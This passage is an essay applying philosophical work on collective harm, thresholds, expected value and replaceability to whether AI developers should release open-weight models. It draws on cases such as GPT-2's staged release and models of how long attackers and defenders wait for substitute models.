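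The set principle also seems to conflict with Parfit's view that a fifth rescuer should not join four people on the platform who can save the miners without her. Her joining would achieve nothing, yet the five would together save a hundred lives. If belonging to a beneficial group gives her a reason to join, she has a reason to do something useless. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) recounts this kind of objection from Ben Eggleston, who argued that the set principle makes mere participation matter and so contradicts Parfit's rejection of shares.

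The conflict affects what the tenth developer should do. If nine equivalent models are already out and attackers need only one, withholding a tenth prevents no harm and deprives the world of 6 units of benefit. Withholding it merely to stay out of the harmful group is like a rescuer standing on the crowded platform while ten people die elsewhere.

Parfit later agreed that his earlier view was wrong, writing in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, that "the mistake was mine". He now thought that the effects of single acts were enough to explain every case, provided we distinguish what would be right if the agent knew all the facts from what is right given the agent's evidence. If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to think that he was killing the man, and so acted wrongly. If they had agreed to shoot together, each did wrong in agreeing, because the agreement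 made the other's shot more likely. The case is harder if each was certain, without any agreement, that the other would shoot. Parfit thought that blame then depended on motive.

Parfit had two further reasons for the change. First, to decide who belongs to the group that helps the thirsty men, we must leave out anyone whose water made no difference to them, so we already need to know the effects of single acts. Second, he revised the case of the lone torturer, replacing him with a torturer's innocent nephew who tries the machine on a holiday. The machines are already half-primed, perhaps by other torturers or by lightning. The effect on the victims is the same in both cases, and Parfit could not see why the cause should matter.

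He still thought it useful to remember what a group does together, because people find it hard to care about tiny effects on large numbers of people. It can also help to imagine the whole effect of one's act falling on a single person. A developer whose release costs ten million people a dollar each could imagine taking ten million dollars from one hospital.

Parfit's new view gives the ten developers definite advice under the maximum rule. If all ten publish, they could have improved the outcome only by all withholding together. When withholding sacrifices no benefit, each should withhold if there is the slightest chance that everyone else will, since this can do no harm and might do good. But here each developer who withholds gives up 6 units of benefit, and Parfit recognised that even a small loss changes the case, because each person then needs to know what the others will do. Let *p*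 be the chance that all nine other developers withhold. Withholding the tenth model avoids an expected 100*p* units of harm but gives up 6 units of benefit, so it is better only if *p* is above 6%.

### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that an act can *help* bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as the act isn't superfluous. She therefore rejects the assumption, which both of Parfit's views leave in place, that an act that makes no difference to an outcome does nothing useful towards it. In *Featured Philosop-her* (Nefsky 2016), she adds that not every causal contribution helps, because some make no progress towards the outcome.

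Her example of a superfluous act is adding money to a parking meter that is already paid up until six o'clock, when parking becomes free. The warden sees a time later than six and writes no ticket, so the extra coins are part of the cause, but there was never any danger of a ticket for lack of coins. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, gives another example. Passengers keep a sinking ship afloat by bailing it out with buckets, but no bucketful helps, because infallible pumps would otherwise have started just in time.

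Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, sets out Nefsky's conditions. An act that could be part of the cause of an outcome can help to bring it about if, at the time of acting,

1. the outcome may occur,
2. the outcome may fail to occur, and
3. it may fail at least partly because too few people act in that way.

In the Drops of Water case, each pint meets all three conditions as long as it isn't yet settled whether enough people will pour. That gives everyone a reason to pour, even if no single pint changes how thirsty anyone feels.

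Nefsky (2023) explains in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* why we need a practical reason of this kind. If the point of giving water were only to express solidarity, holding up a supportive banner would do just as well. Similarly, a developer that wanted only to show concern about misuse could publish its model and donate to hospital security.

When the account is applied to a tenth equivalent release, the act is withholding a model and the outcome is avoiding the 100 units of harm. If nine models are out and attackers need only one, the harm can no longer be avoided, so the first condition fails. Withholding the tenth model is as superfluous as the extra coins, and on Nefsky's account the developer has no reason of this kind to do it. Because nobody can recall published weights, every later developer is in the same position once the first model is out.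 Under the threshold rule, developers have this reason until the fourth model is released. Under the sum rule, the tenth release still adds 10 units of harm, so the developer has an ordinary reason to withhold it.

The account therefore gives a developer a reason to hold back only while the harm is still avoidable. If the developer waits and a rival publishes first, that reason disappears, even though the developer has done nothing.

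Even when the outcome is open, possibility may be too weak a condition. Fanciullo imagines that a single machine replaces the 9,999 other people in Nefsky's version of the Drops of Water, and will release either all 9,999 pints or none. Adding one's own pint then seems pointless, since it is too little to matter alone and nobody will notice it among the rest. Yet Nefsky's conditions appear to hold. Nefsky could reply that a machine doesn't *act*, so the thirst can't be due to too few acts of pouring. Fanciullo finds it hard to believe that the pint's usefulness could depend on whether people or machines supply the rest.

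Release decisions can have the same structure without any machines. Suppose eight developers always copy the market leader, so that either all nine publish or none does, and the harm occurs once four models are released. A tenth developer can't affect the harm, because nine releases are enough to cause it without the tenth, and the tenth alone is too few. But the harm may still come about because too few developers withheld, so on Nefsky's conditions withholding would help. The reply about machines doesn't apply here, since developers do act.

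Asker questions how much such a reason weighs. Nefsky wants it to be strong enough that a minor gain in convenience doesn't easily outweigh it, and to apply across the whole range of collective cases. Asker argues that Nefsky's account cannot meet both demands. The difficulty is serious in the tenth developer's case, because the 6 units of benefit it would give up are much more than a convenience.

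Hindriks's *The Problem of Insignificant Hands* sets a stricter test, under which people have a duty to contribute only if they can raise the probability of the good outcome to an appropriate extent. If a developer's nine rivals all publish or all withhold together, the developer fails this test under the threshold rule and so has no duty to withhold, which seems right. If the nine decide separately, exactly three of them might publish, and withholding the tenth model would then prevent all 100 units of harm.

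## Does a small chance of crossing a threshold count for enough?

When harm depends on a threshold, a developer usually can't tell whether its own release will cross it. Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan are consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. They think we can condemn many seemingly harmless acts by counting expected harm, which is the size of the harm times the chance of causing it, even if an act will almost certainly change nothing.

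The argument comes from a debate about eating meat. Singer wrote in 1980 that utilitarians value a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 100,000 chickens as much as the certainty of saving ten. On this view, a vegetarian who will probably never affect a farm has as strong a reason to avoid meat as someone who is sure to save ten chickens.

### The butcher's chickens

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives the most detailed version. His butcher doesn't order a new chicken every time he sells one, but orders a crate of 25 whenever he has sold 25. Kagan imagines a light over the counter that is normally green and flashes yellow when the next sale will trigger an order. A customer who sees green can buy a chicken without affecting any others, while one who sees yellow knows that her purchase will condemn another 25. Real shops have no such light, so as far as she knows, she has a 1 in 25 chance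 of triggering an order for 25 chickens. The expected effect of her purchase is

1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken

The size of the crate doesn't change the expected harm. If the butcher ordered 100 chickens at a time, a shopper would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing 100 more to suffer, which is still one chicken on average. Kagan concludes that she shouldn't buy the chicken if its suffering outweighs her pleasure in eating it, even though most purchases do no harm.

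The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose that *n* people act, that their acts bring a total benefit *G*, and that one of the acts triggers a harm *B*. If each act brings an equal share of the benefit and is equally likely to be the trigger, then

expected net value of one act = *G*/*n* − *B*/*n*

This is negative whenever the total harm exceeds the total benefit. For the ten developers, with 60 units of benefit and 100 of harm, it is 6 − 10 = −4. A developer with no idea whether its release is pivotal would therefore withhold under the threshold rule, just as it would under the sum rule.

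Kagan then corrects the example by noting that the butcher's order depends on the day's total, so a customer's place in the queue doesn't matter. If customers buy 67 chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one customer had stayed at home. That includes the person who bought the fiftieth chicken, since the next customer would have triggered the order instead. If the total is exactly 50, any one of the fifty customers could have reduced the order to one crate by staying at home. The chance that the total is an exact multiple of 25 is still 1 in 25, so the expected effect is the same.

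Information can change the answer. If a reliable caller tells the customer that the shop will sell exactly 66 other chickens that day, she knows that buying one will make no difference. Kagan accepts that consequentialists then have no objection to her purchase, unless it encourages other people to eat meat.

### When does one act have the average effect?

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, agree with Kagan that buying a chicken usually has a significant expected effect, but they don't think the chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens has to be 1 in 25. Their formula covers any pattern of thresholds. Let *P*(*n*) be the probability that exactly *n* other people act, and *H*(*n*) the expected harm when *n* people act in total. Then

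expected harm of one more act = sum over all *n* of *P*(*n*) × [*H*(*n* + 1) − *H*(*n*)]

To calculate the expected harm of one act, we take the harm it would add for each possible number of other people who act, multiply that harm by the probability of that number, and add up the results. Isaacs and colleagues describe two conditions, either of which is enough to bring the total close to the average effect of many acts.

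One condition is that the next act matters about as much as each later act. A million purchases have a total effect equal to the sum of the effects of each successive purchase, so if those effects are similar, each must be close to the average. Isaacs and colleagues think this condition holds for chicken purchases in the United States because a million extra purchases in a week would amount to fewer than three per supermarket. It would be strange if one customer's effect depended heavily on two or three other sales in the same shop, or on sales in distant cities.

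The other condition is that nobody knows the total precisely. A customer who can't tell where the total lies has to average over the jumps at thresholds and the gaps between them, even if the gaps are large. Isaacs and colleagues illustrate this with an economic estimate that a million extra purchases lead farms to raise about 760,000 extra chickens, or 0.76 per purchase. They suppose that someone expects Americans to eat about 9.6 billion chickens in a year, with a standard deviation of 10 million. If a million extra purchases never add more than two million chickens, the expected effect of one purchase is at least 0.68 chickens, however unevenly production responds to sales. They don't take the exact figure literally, but it is well above zero.

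### An unknown danger level

The same reasoning works when the threshold is a level of capability instead of a number of releases. Suppose we could rate the best open-weight model on a 100-point scale, and that somewhere on the scale is a danger level. Once an open-weight model passes it, a disaster follows that costs 10,000 units, or ten billion dollars. If the level is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale, a release that raises open capability by one point has a 1 in 100 chance of crossing it. Its expected cost is

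1/100 × 10,000 = 100 units

A release that raised open capability by ten points would add 1,000 units of expected harm, while one that only equalled the best open-weight model would add none. A hundred one-point steps would add up to the full 10,000 units, so all of the expected harm is counted, whereas some can be left out when ten developers publish at once.

The answer depends on what people know about the danger level. Suppose the best open-weight model is at 60 and a developer is about to publish one at 61.

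| What people know about the danger level | Chance of crossing it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| It is somewhere on the scale | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| It is above 60 | 1 in 40 | 250 |
| It is between 60 and 70 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 |
| It is above 80 | 0 | 0 |
| An earlier release passed it | 0 | 0 |

The expected loss from one more point rises from 100 to 250 units when people learn that every release so far has been safe, because the danger level has to be somewhere and ruling out the first 60 points leaves only 40 where it could be. A good safety record is more reassuring if there may be no danger level at all. If the chance of that was 50% at the start, the expected loss from one more point begins at 50 units and rises only to about 71 once 60 points have proved safe.

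A quiet period after a release doesn't prove that the release was safe, because attackers need time to learn what a model can do. If nobody can yet tell whether the model at 60 passed the danger level, the expected harm from the next step stays at 100. After a disaster, further steps add no expected harm only if there isn't a second, worse danger level higher up the scale.

### Buffers and waste

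Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, objects that we often know too much for Kagan's formula to apply. In his example, Richard prints paper T-shirts in his basement and has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month for many years. He prints 20,000 at the start of each month, and would print 25,000 only if he had sold more than 18,000 the month before. Crossing that threshold would lead to 5,000 extra shirts, but a customer who knows Richard's sales record can be almost certain that this month's total won't be exactly 18,001. The chance of that total is far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero extra shirts instead of one.

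Budolfson thinks the meat trade works similarly. Some meat always goes out of date in shops and warehouses and becomes pet food, and this slack can absorb a small change in sales before any farmer notices. Many cattle ranchers also raise as many animals as their land and budget allow, almost regardless of tiny changes in price. On his account, buffers don't have to be large, as long as they are reliable, and the chance of triggering an effect depends much more on the distance to the next threshold than on the number of people involved. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), describes the claim as one about being "disproportionately confident", relative to the averages, that the threshold is far away.

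Isaacs and colleagues accept the T-shirt example but deny that shoppers are usually in that position. They point out that waste doesn't by itself reduce a customer's effect. Suppose one shop orders exactly the number of chickens it expects to sell, and another orders a thousand more and throws away what is left. The second shop is more wasteful, but its order changes with its sales in the same way. The fact that messages get lost between the shop and the farm doesn't show that one purchase has little effect either. If only one message in ten got through, the effect of one purchase would shrink to a tenth, but so would the effect of a million purchases, and we know from economic data that a million purchases do have a large effect.

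A buffer therefore protects a customer only if she knows that the total is well inside it. Richard's customers can easily know this, but knowing it about national chicken sales would take far more precise information than any shopper has. Budolfson agrees with Isaacs and colleagues that the formula can give a figure far below the average, but they disagree about how often people have the necessary information.

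### Harms without a sharp trigger

Julia Nefsky objects that some harms may have no trigger. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, distinguishes harms that occur at a tipping point from those that build up gradually, as in Parfit's case of the torturers. If no single turn of the torturers' switch makes the victim feel worse, no turn has any chance of being decisive, so the expected harm of each turn is zero, however large the total harm.

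Kagan concedes that such cases would defeat his argument, so he tries to prove they are impossible. Suppose we ask the victim after every turn whether he is in pain. He says no at the start and yes after a thousand turns, so his answer must change at some point. At that point, Kagan argues, one turn has made a difference the victim can feel.

Barnett's *No Free Lunch* reports Nefsky's two replies to Kagan's argument. If the argument is about the pain itself, it resembles the *sorites* paradox, in which removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else, yet removing enough grains does. Philosophers still disagree about how to resolve that paradox, so we can't take it as proof that every gradual change has a sharp boundary. If the argument is about the victim's answers, he might answer differently without feeling any different. Spiekermann compares pain with colour. People may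 be unable to distinguish any two neighbouring patches in a long series, yet easily distinguish the first from the last.

Barnett avoids this dispute with a different argument about thirst. Ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one on each step, and each step has a canteen. The bottom canteen holds one drop of water, the next holds two, and so on up to 10,000 drops, which make a pint. The traveller at the bottom suggests that everyone else move down a step and that she go to the top. If a single drop never makes a difference to anyone's thirst, the other 9,999 are no worse off and she gains almost a pint, so the total suffering falls. But if all the travellers feel thirst in the same way, rearranging them among the same canteens can't reduce the total. Barnett concludes that one drop can make a difference.

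Chappell thinks Nefsky's examples often depend on vague words for precise things. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), he discusses a fishing ground where it may be vague whether the fish population is "healthy", but the number of fish is exact. Recovery may depend on luck as well as on the size of the catch, so nobody could say in advance which extra fish would be one too many. Chappell replies that, in the actual circumstances, some increase in the catch still makes the difference to whether the population recovers.

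Not knowing where a threshold lies is therefore different from there being no threshold. If a threshold exists, each act has some chance of crossing it, and we can at least try to estimate the expected harm. If none exists, there is no chance of crossing to multiply by the harm. Isaacs and colleagues add that a vague effect is still substantial if every reasonable way of making it precise gives a substantial figure, even though no single figure is correct.

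### Which objection applies to model releases?

Vagueness is a minor problem for harms such as break-ins at hospitals, which are definite events even though the phrase "dangerous capability" has no exact boundary. The argument also doesn't require a sudden jump in harm. If the 10,000 units of harm build up evenly as open capability rises from 40 to 60, each one-point step adds 500 units, and nobody has to identify the step that caused the disaster. Nefsky's objection is stronger for harms like the loss of public trust in photographs, since there may be no particular fake after which people stop believing what they see. Chappell could still reply that trust declines by degrees, and that a further small decline is a small harm.

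Buffers matter more, though they work differently for model releases. Meat passes through many companies between the farm and the customer, and a wholesaler can absorb the effect of one purchase, but an attacker can download a model directly from the site where the developer published it. There are also only a handful of developers, and each release is a large step, so a developer can't compare itself to one shopper among millions.

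Having few contributors also weakens the argument, because the averaging in Isaacs and colleagues' formula depends on ignorance about what others will do. Ten companies that watch each other closely may know a great deal. Suppose that the harm occurs at four releases, that everyone knows this, and that each of a developer's nine rivals decides independently whether to publish. The developer's own release is pivotal only if exactly three rivals publish. If each publishes with probability *p*, the chance of this is

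84 × *p*³ × (1 − *p*)⁶

since there are 84 ways to choose three rivals out of nine. Multiplying by 100 units gives the expected harm.

| Chance that each rival publishes | Expected harm of the tenth developer's release |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 26.7 |
| 50% | 16.4 |
| 70% | 2.1 |
| 90% | 0.006 |

With 6 units of benefit at stake, the developer should withhold at 30% and 50%, but publish at 10%, 70% and 90%. At 90%, the total is so likely to be far past the threshold that one more release almost never matters. All ten developers can therefore do this calculation correctly, publish their models, and together cause 100 units of harm. This is Budolfson's objection applied to rival companies instead of T-shirt buyers.

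The capability scale gives a different result, because a developer can test its model against the best one already available. If its model is weaker in every way that matters to attackers, the developer is like the customer who sees a green light. If its model is stronger, the developer may be raising open capability by several points at once, through a range where nobody knows the danger level. The objection therefore gives more support to developers releasing weaker models than to those releasing the most capable ones.

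A leading developer could still claim a buffer if it had good evidence that its model was well below the danger level. OpenAI looked for such evidence before releasing gpt-oss by training a version of it to be as dangerous as possible. Hospitals and banks may also have spare security staff who can handle a few more attacks. But a developer can rely on that spare capacity only if it knows roughly how much is left, which Richard's customers could estimate from years of sales figures.

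The expected harm also shrinks if somebody else would cross the threshold soon afterwards. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, discusses Budolfson's claim that if one car trip pushed emissions past a threshold, another would have done so an imperceptible moment later. With only a few AI developers, the delay could be months, which might give defenders time to repair their software. But Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, points out that if someone else is certain to do the same thing with equivalent results, the expected difference is zero, however serious the harm. That excuse would apply even if the chance of crossing the threshold were large.

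### Where would the probability come from?

The calculation is reliable only if the probability used in it is accurate. In the example of the danger level, a release with 50 units of benefit is worth making only if its chance of causing the disaster is below 0.5%. It is hard to see what test could distinguish a 0.3% chance from a 1% chance. Economists can use decades of sales data to estimate how farms respond to demand, but there is no comparable record of disasters caused by open-weight models.

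Assuming that the danger level is equally likely to lie anywhere doesn't solve the problem, because the answer depends on the choice of scale. Suppose we measured models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and that this length doubled with every ten points on the original scale. If the danger level were equally likely to lie at any task length, half the probability would fall in the top ten points of the original scale. The step from 60 to 61 would then have an expected harm of about 45 units instead of 100. Only the scale has changed, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one to the other.

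Nefsky raises a similar worry about climate change. Even if a car trip has a tiny chance of doing harm, we may be unable to put a number on that chance and weigh it against the trip's benefits. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, reply that we can often compare expected effects without precise probabilities. They are confident, for example, that organising a union is far more likely to achieve something than arguing with hostile strangers on social media. A developer could similarly judge that a model ten points ahead of the best open one is riskier than a model one point ahead. But it couldn't conclude from this ranking alone whether either risk is greater than the benefits.

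The difficulty is worse when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose someone claims that a release has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a billion units of damage, which is more than the world economy produces in several years. The expected cost is 1,000 units, enough to outweigh all the benefits in the examples above. If the chance were a hundred times smaller, the expected cost would still be 10 units, more than the 6 units of benefit from one of the ten releases. Some people accept this result, while others think a method is flawed if it lets such remote possibilities decide what a company should do.

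Isaacs and colleagues warn against relying on intuition about small probabilities, because psychologists have found that people often round them down to zero. Nefsky worries about giving them too much weight. She compares a woman who drives a large car for fun every Sunday with one who lives frugally and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. If a single drive by each produces the same emissions, the two drives have the same expected harm. A tiny chance of harm that is enough to make the first drive wrong may then make the second wrong too. A strict expected-value rule would also treat a university's only model the same as a company's twentieth if both raised open capability by the same amount and brought the same benefits.

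Open release may also have a tiny chance of producing a large benefit. A supporter could claim a one-in-a-million chance that the same model helps researchers prevent a disaster that would do a billion units of harm, and there would be no more evidence for that figure than for the chance of crossing the threshold.

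## Does it matter that someone else would release a similar model anyway?

A developer whose release would clearly do harm has another excuse available, which is that a rival would soon have published a similar model. Set out in steps, the replaceability argument runs as follows:

1. If this developer withholds its model, another developer will publish one that gives attackers the same capability.
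2. The harm will then be as great as if this developer had published.
3. Harm counts against publishing only if withholding would reduce it.
4. So the harm doesn't count against publishing.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The first two are predictions about what will happen. The third is a moral claim that consequentialists accept, and it is the premise philosophers have argued about most.

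### Glover's weapons scientist

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that someone else would do the same thing anyway. One of his main examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that his country should not do this research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer or a police torturer could say the same, since there is always another applicant. Few people accept the excuse in those cases, yet it is hard to refute if we judge acts by their consequences.

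Glover treats the excuse separately from the claim that one person's act makes only a small difference. He answers that claim much as Parfit later did with the Harmless Torturers. If every villager has a bowl of a hundred beans and a hundred bandits each take one bean from every bowl, nobody notices any single theft, but the villagers go hungry. Glover counts each bandit's act as a hundredth of the harm. This answer doesn't work for the weapons scientist, because his refusal wouldn't reduce the harm by even a hundredth.

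Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't help much either. Glover takes up David Lyons's point that the question has to include every relevant fact about the act. The scientist should therefore ask what would happen if everyone took such jobs *when an equally qualified replacement was waiting*, and the answer is that nothing would change. Leaving out the replacement gives a different answer, but ignoring what others will do can lead to disaster. For example, a country that ignored its enemies' likely response might disarm alone and be destroyed.

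Glover's more promising reply is that the choice has side effects. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can look for more useful research, which his replacement might never have done. If he refuses on principle, weapons work loses a little standing among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Such influence can also reinforce itself, as in a run on a currency, where each sale makes other people more likely to sell. Glover calls this a spiral. He writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". He admits that side effects may not be enough to condemn an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects for taking the job. They should matter more for a leading AI company, whose decisions its rivals watch closely.

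Some people would refuse the job whatever the consequences, and so would reject the third premise. Glover names their principle after Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come to rule the world, but not with his help. Parfit's set principle also rejects the premise. Glover objects that other people may suffer because we want to avoid doing wrong ourselves. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If the traveller shoots one, the soldiers will free the rest. Glover thinks that admiring a man who can't bring himself to shoot doesn't require us to agree that he made the right choice.

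The scientist's case also differs from a model release because only one person can take the job. If the scientist takes it, his replacement doesn't, whereas publishing a model doesn't stop a rival from publishing too. When a developer says that someone else would release a similar model anyway, the result of going ahead may be two models in the world instead of one. Under the sum rule, each model does its own damage, so the rival's release is no excuse.

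Glover also imagines a scientist who takes the job in order to work slowly and keep out someone more eager. A careful developer might similarly hope to draw users away from a careless rival, but attackers can still download whichever model suits them better.

### When and why would the other model appear?

Under the maximum rule, the excuse is stronger, because a second equivalent model adds no harm once both are out. But the other model's timing matters, and so does the reason for its release. Suppose defenders need ten months to repair the flaws that a new model can find, and attackers with the model do 10 units of harm a month until the repairs are complete. If the developer publishes today and repairs begin today, the total is 100 units. What withholding achieves depends on the other developers:

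| What the other developers do | Total harm if this developer withholds | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| One has already published an equivalent model | 100 | 0 |
| One will publish in four months, and repairs begin today | 60 | 40 |
| One will publish in four months, and repairs begin only then | 100 | 0 |
| They will publish only if this developer does | 0 | 100 |

If a rival will publish a similar model in four months regardless, withholding delays release by only four months. The delay is valuable only if defenders use it, in which case attackers have six months left instead of ten. Withholding also delays the benefits. If the model's 6 units of benefit arrive evenly over the ten months, a four-month wait loses 2.4 units. That loss is small compared with avoiding 40 units of harm, but it achieves nothing if nobody starts on the repairs.

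A developer will seldom be certain what its rivals will do. Suppose there is a 90% chance that one publishes in four months, and a 10% chance that none publishes before the repairs are complete. If repairs begin today, withholding avoids an expected

0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46 units

Even a small chance that nobody else will release a similar model adds to the case for withholding. A developer with a model to promote has a motive to treat a 90% chance that someone else will release one as a certainty.

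The excuse fails completely if rivals would publish only because this developer went first, since the developer would then have caused the releases it cites in its defence. Rivals might publish to win back customers, or they might build their own models from the published weights or by *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's answers. The excuse is also circular if all ten developers rely on it. Each predicts that the others will publish, and the predictions may come true only because everyone makes them.

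### What is a delay worth?

Delaying a model's release may give programmers enough time to fix software flaws but not give users enough time to install the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study of fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers before it protects anyone.

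Attackers and defenders may also adapt at different speeds. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of open release named Papadatos says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, by contrast, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. If he is right, withholding a model also delays those defences.

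Some preparations take much longer than a software update. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They now plan to move their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

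The case supports parts of both sides' arguments. Two companies made such discoveries separately, so others probably can too. The joint statement also accepts that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But secrecy can still be worthwhile if it lasts until the vulnerable systems have been replaced.

A delay also lets a developer learn how people misuse a hosted model, and perhaps find that its fears were exaggerated. The developer can still publish the weights later.

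### GPT-2 and the people who copied it

OpenAI tried to use time in this way in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its day, and declined to publish the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. That was 264 days after the announcement, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

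In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed such models to learn how to detect machine-written text.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced earlier that summer that he would publish a copy of GPT-2 too. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to. He didn't think GPT-2 was especially dangerous, but he wanted researchers to get used to holding back when colleagues raised safety concerns, before someone built a model that was. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original.

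Gokaslan and Cohen's release supports the replaceability argument, since OpenAI's caution had led to a delay of only about six months before two people with modest means published a model of the same size. Leahy's decision is evidence against it, because he could have released a similar model and OpenAI's example helped persuade him not to. This is the kind of side effect Glover had in mind, but it didn't last, as Leahy later co-founded EleutherAI, which published open-weight alternatives to GPT-2's successor.

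The episode provides little evidence about whether the delay prevented harm. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and no obvious wave of harm followed the full release. The wait may have been unnecessary, but nobody could have been sure of that in February. Replication has since become much more expensive. Two graduates could no longer train a copy of a leading model from scratch, so any substitute has to come from one of a few organisations, each of which can decide to withhold its model.

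### Who has to wait longer?

Withholding a model delays defenders as well as attackers. Daniel Commey models this in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* by comparing how long each group waits for a substitute. The attackers here are sophisticated ones, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group. While the developer withholds its model, they might build a similar one, steal it, buy access through a middleman or use a rival's release. Defenders look for a substitute too. Each group has a constant rate of success, λ, so the chance that it has found a substitute after *t* years is

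1 − e^(−λ*t*)

and its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline uses a rate of 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which gives average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates are illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones. They imply the following chances:

| Time since the developer withheld its model | Attackers have a substitute | Defenders have a substitute |
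|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 38% | 30% |
| 1 year | 61% | 50% |
| 2 years | 85% | 75% |

To compare the groups over the whole future, Commey adds up the time that each can expect to have a substitute, and gives later years less weight. With a discount rate ρ, the total is

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

With the baseline discount rate of 0.35, this comes to 2.09 discounted years for attackers and 1.90 for defenders. Immediate release would give both groups 2.86. Withholding therefore reduces attackers' access by 0.77 years and defenders' by 0.95. The formula increases with λ, so withholding gives attackers more expected access than defenders exactly when attackers find substitutes faster. This is only true on average, since at the baseline rates defenders would find a substitute first about 42% of the time.

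This result doesn't by itself favour release, because withholding still delays attackers. The loss to defenders may be worth accepting if attackers would do much more harm with the model than defenders could prevent. A year from now, release would make a difference to either group only if that group still lacked a substitute, and the chance of that is 39% for attackers and 50% for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release does net harm on that date when each unit of capability does more than about 1.3 times as much harm in attackers' hands as it prevents in defenders' hands.

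Release also matters for amateurs. Someone who could never steal or build a model may have no substitute, so release gives that person the model's whole capability. Published weights are also permanent. Even at the baseline rates, where attackers are faster, Commey finds that immediate release does slightly worse than giving selected defenders early access for 1.72 years and then publishing the weights with safeguards. The exact length means little because Commey's model allowed at most two years of early access.

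Commey also ran his model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the AI model under controlled access was best in 18% of them, but this share varied between 8% and 32% when he narrowed or widened the range of assumptions. A more general result, from a simplified version of his model, is that the case for release gets stronger as attackers get faster, because withholding then achieves less. There may be a speed above which release is better. But if amateurs would do enough harm, withholding is better however fast the sophisticated attackers are.

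A head start for defenders is useful only if they finish in time. If selected defenders put protections in place at a rate μ, and the developer publishes after τ years, the chance that they finish before attackers get the model by any route is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. At the baseline, where μ is 2.5, a head start of three months gives a 42% chance, six months gives 60% and a year gives 70%. No head start, however long, could raise it above 72%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), even a year gives only an 11% chance.

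The model fits the replaceability argument imperfectly because it assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. When a rival publishes its weights, both groups can download them on the same day. Their waiting times can differ only if one group gets a substitute sooner by another route, such as theft or a private deal, or puts the downloaded weights to use faster. If both groups mostly depend on the next open release, a developer that withholds its own weights delays them about equally.

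### How quickly do open-weight models catch up?

Several researchers have measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, whose developers withhold the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general capability. It also has an index of hacking skill, which Barry used in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). For each new open-weight model, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

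| Source | Open-weight models | Skill | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Releases from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, July 2026 | General | 95 days |
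| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | General | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | General | 175 days |

These figures suggest that a company withholding a leading model can expect an open-weight model to match it in about two to seven months. They don't show a steady trend, since AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell after 2025 but Barry's later estimate is no shorter.

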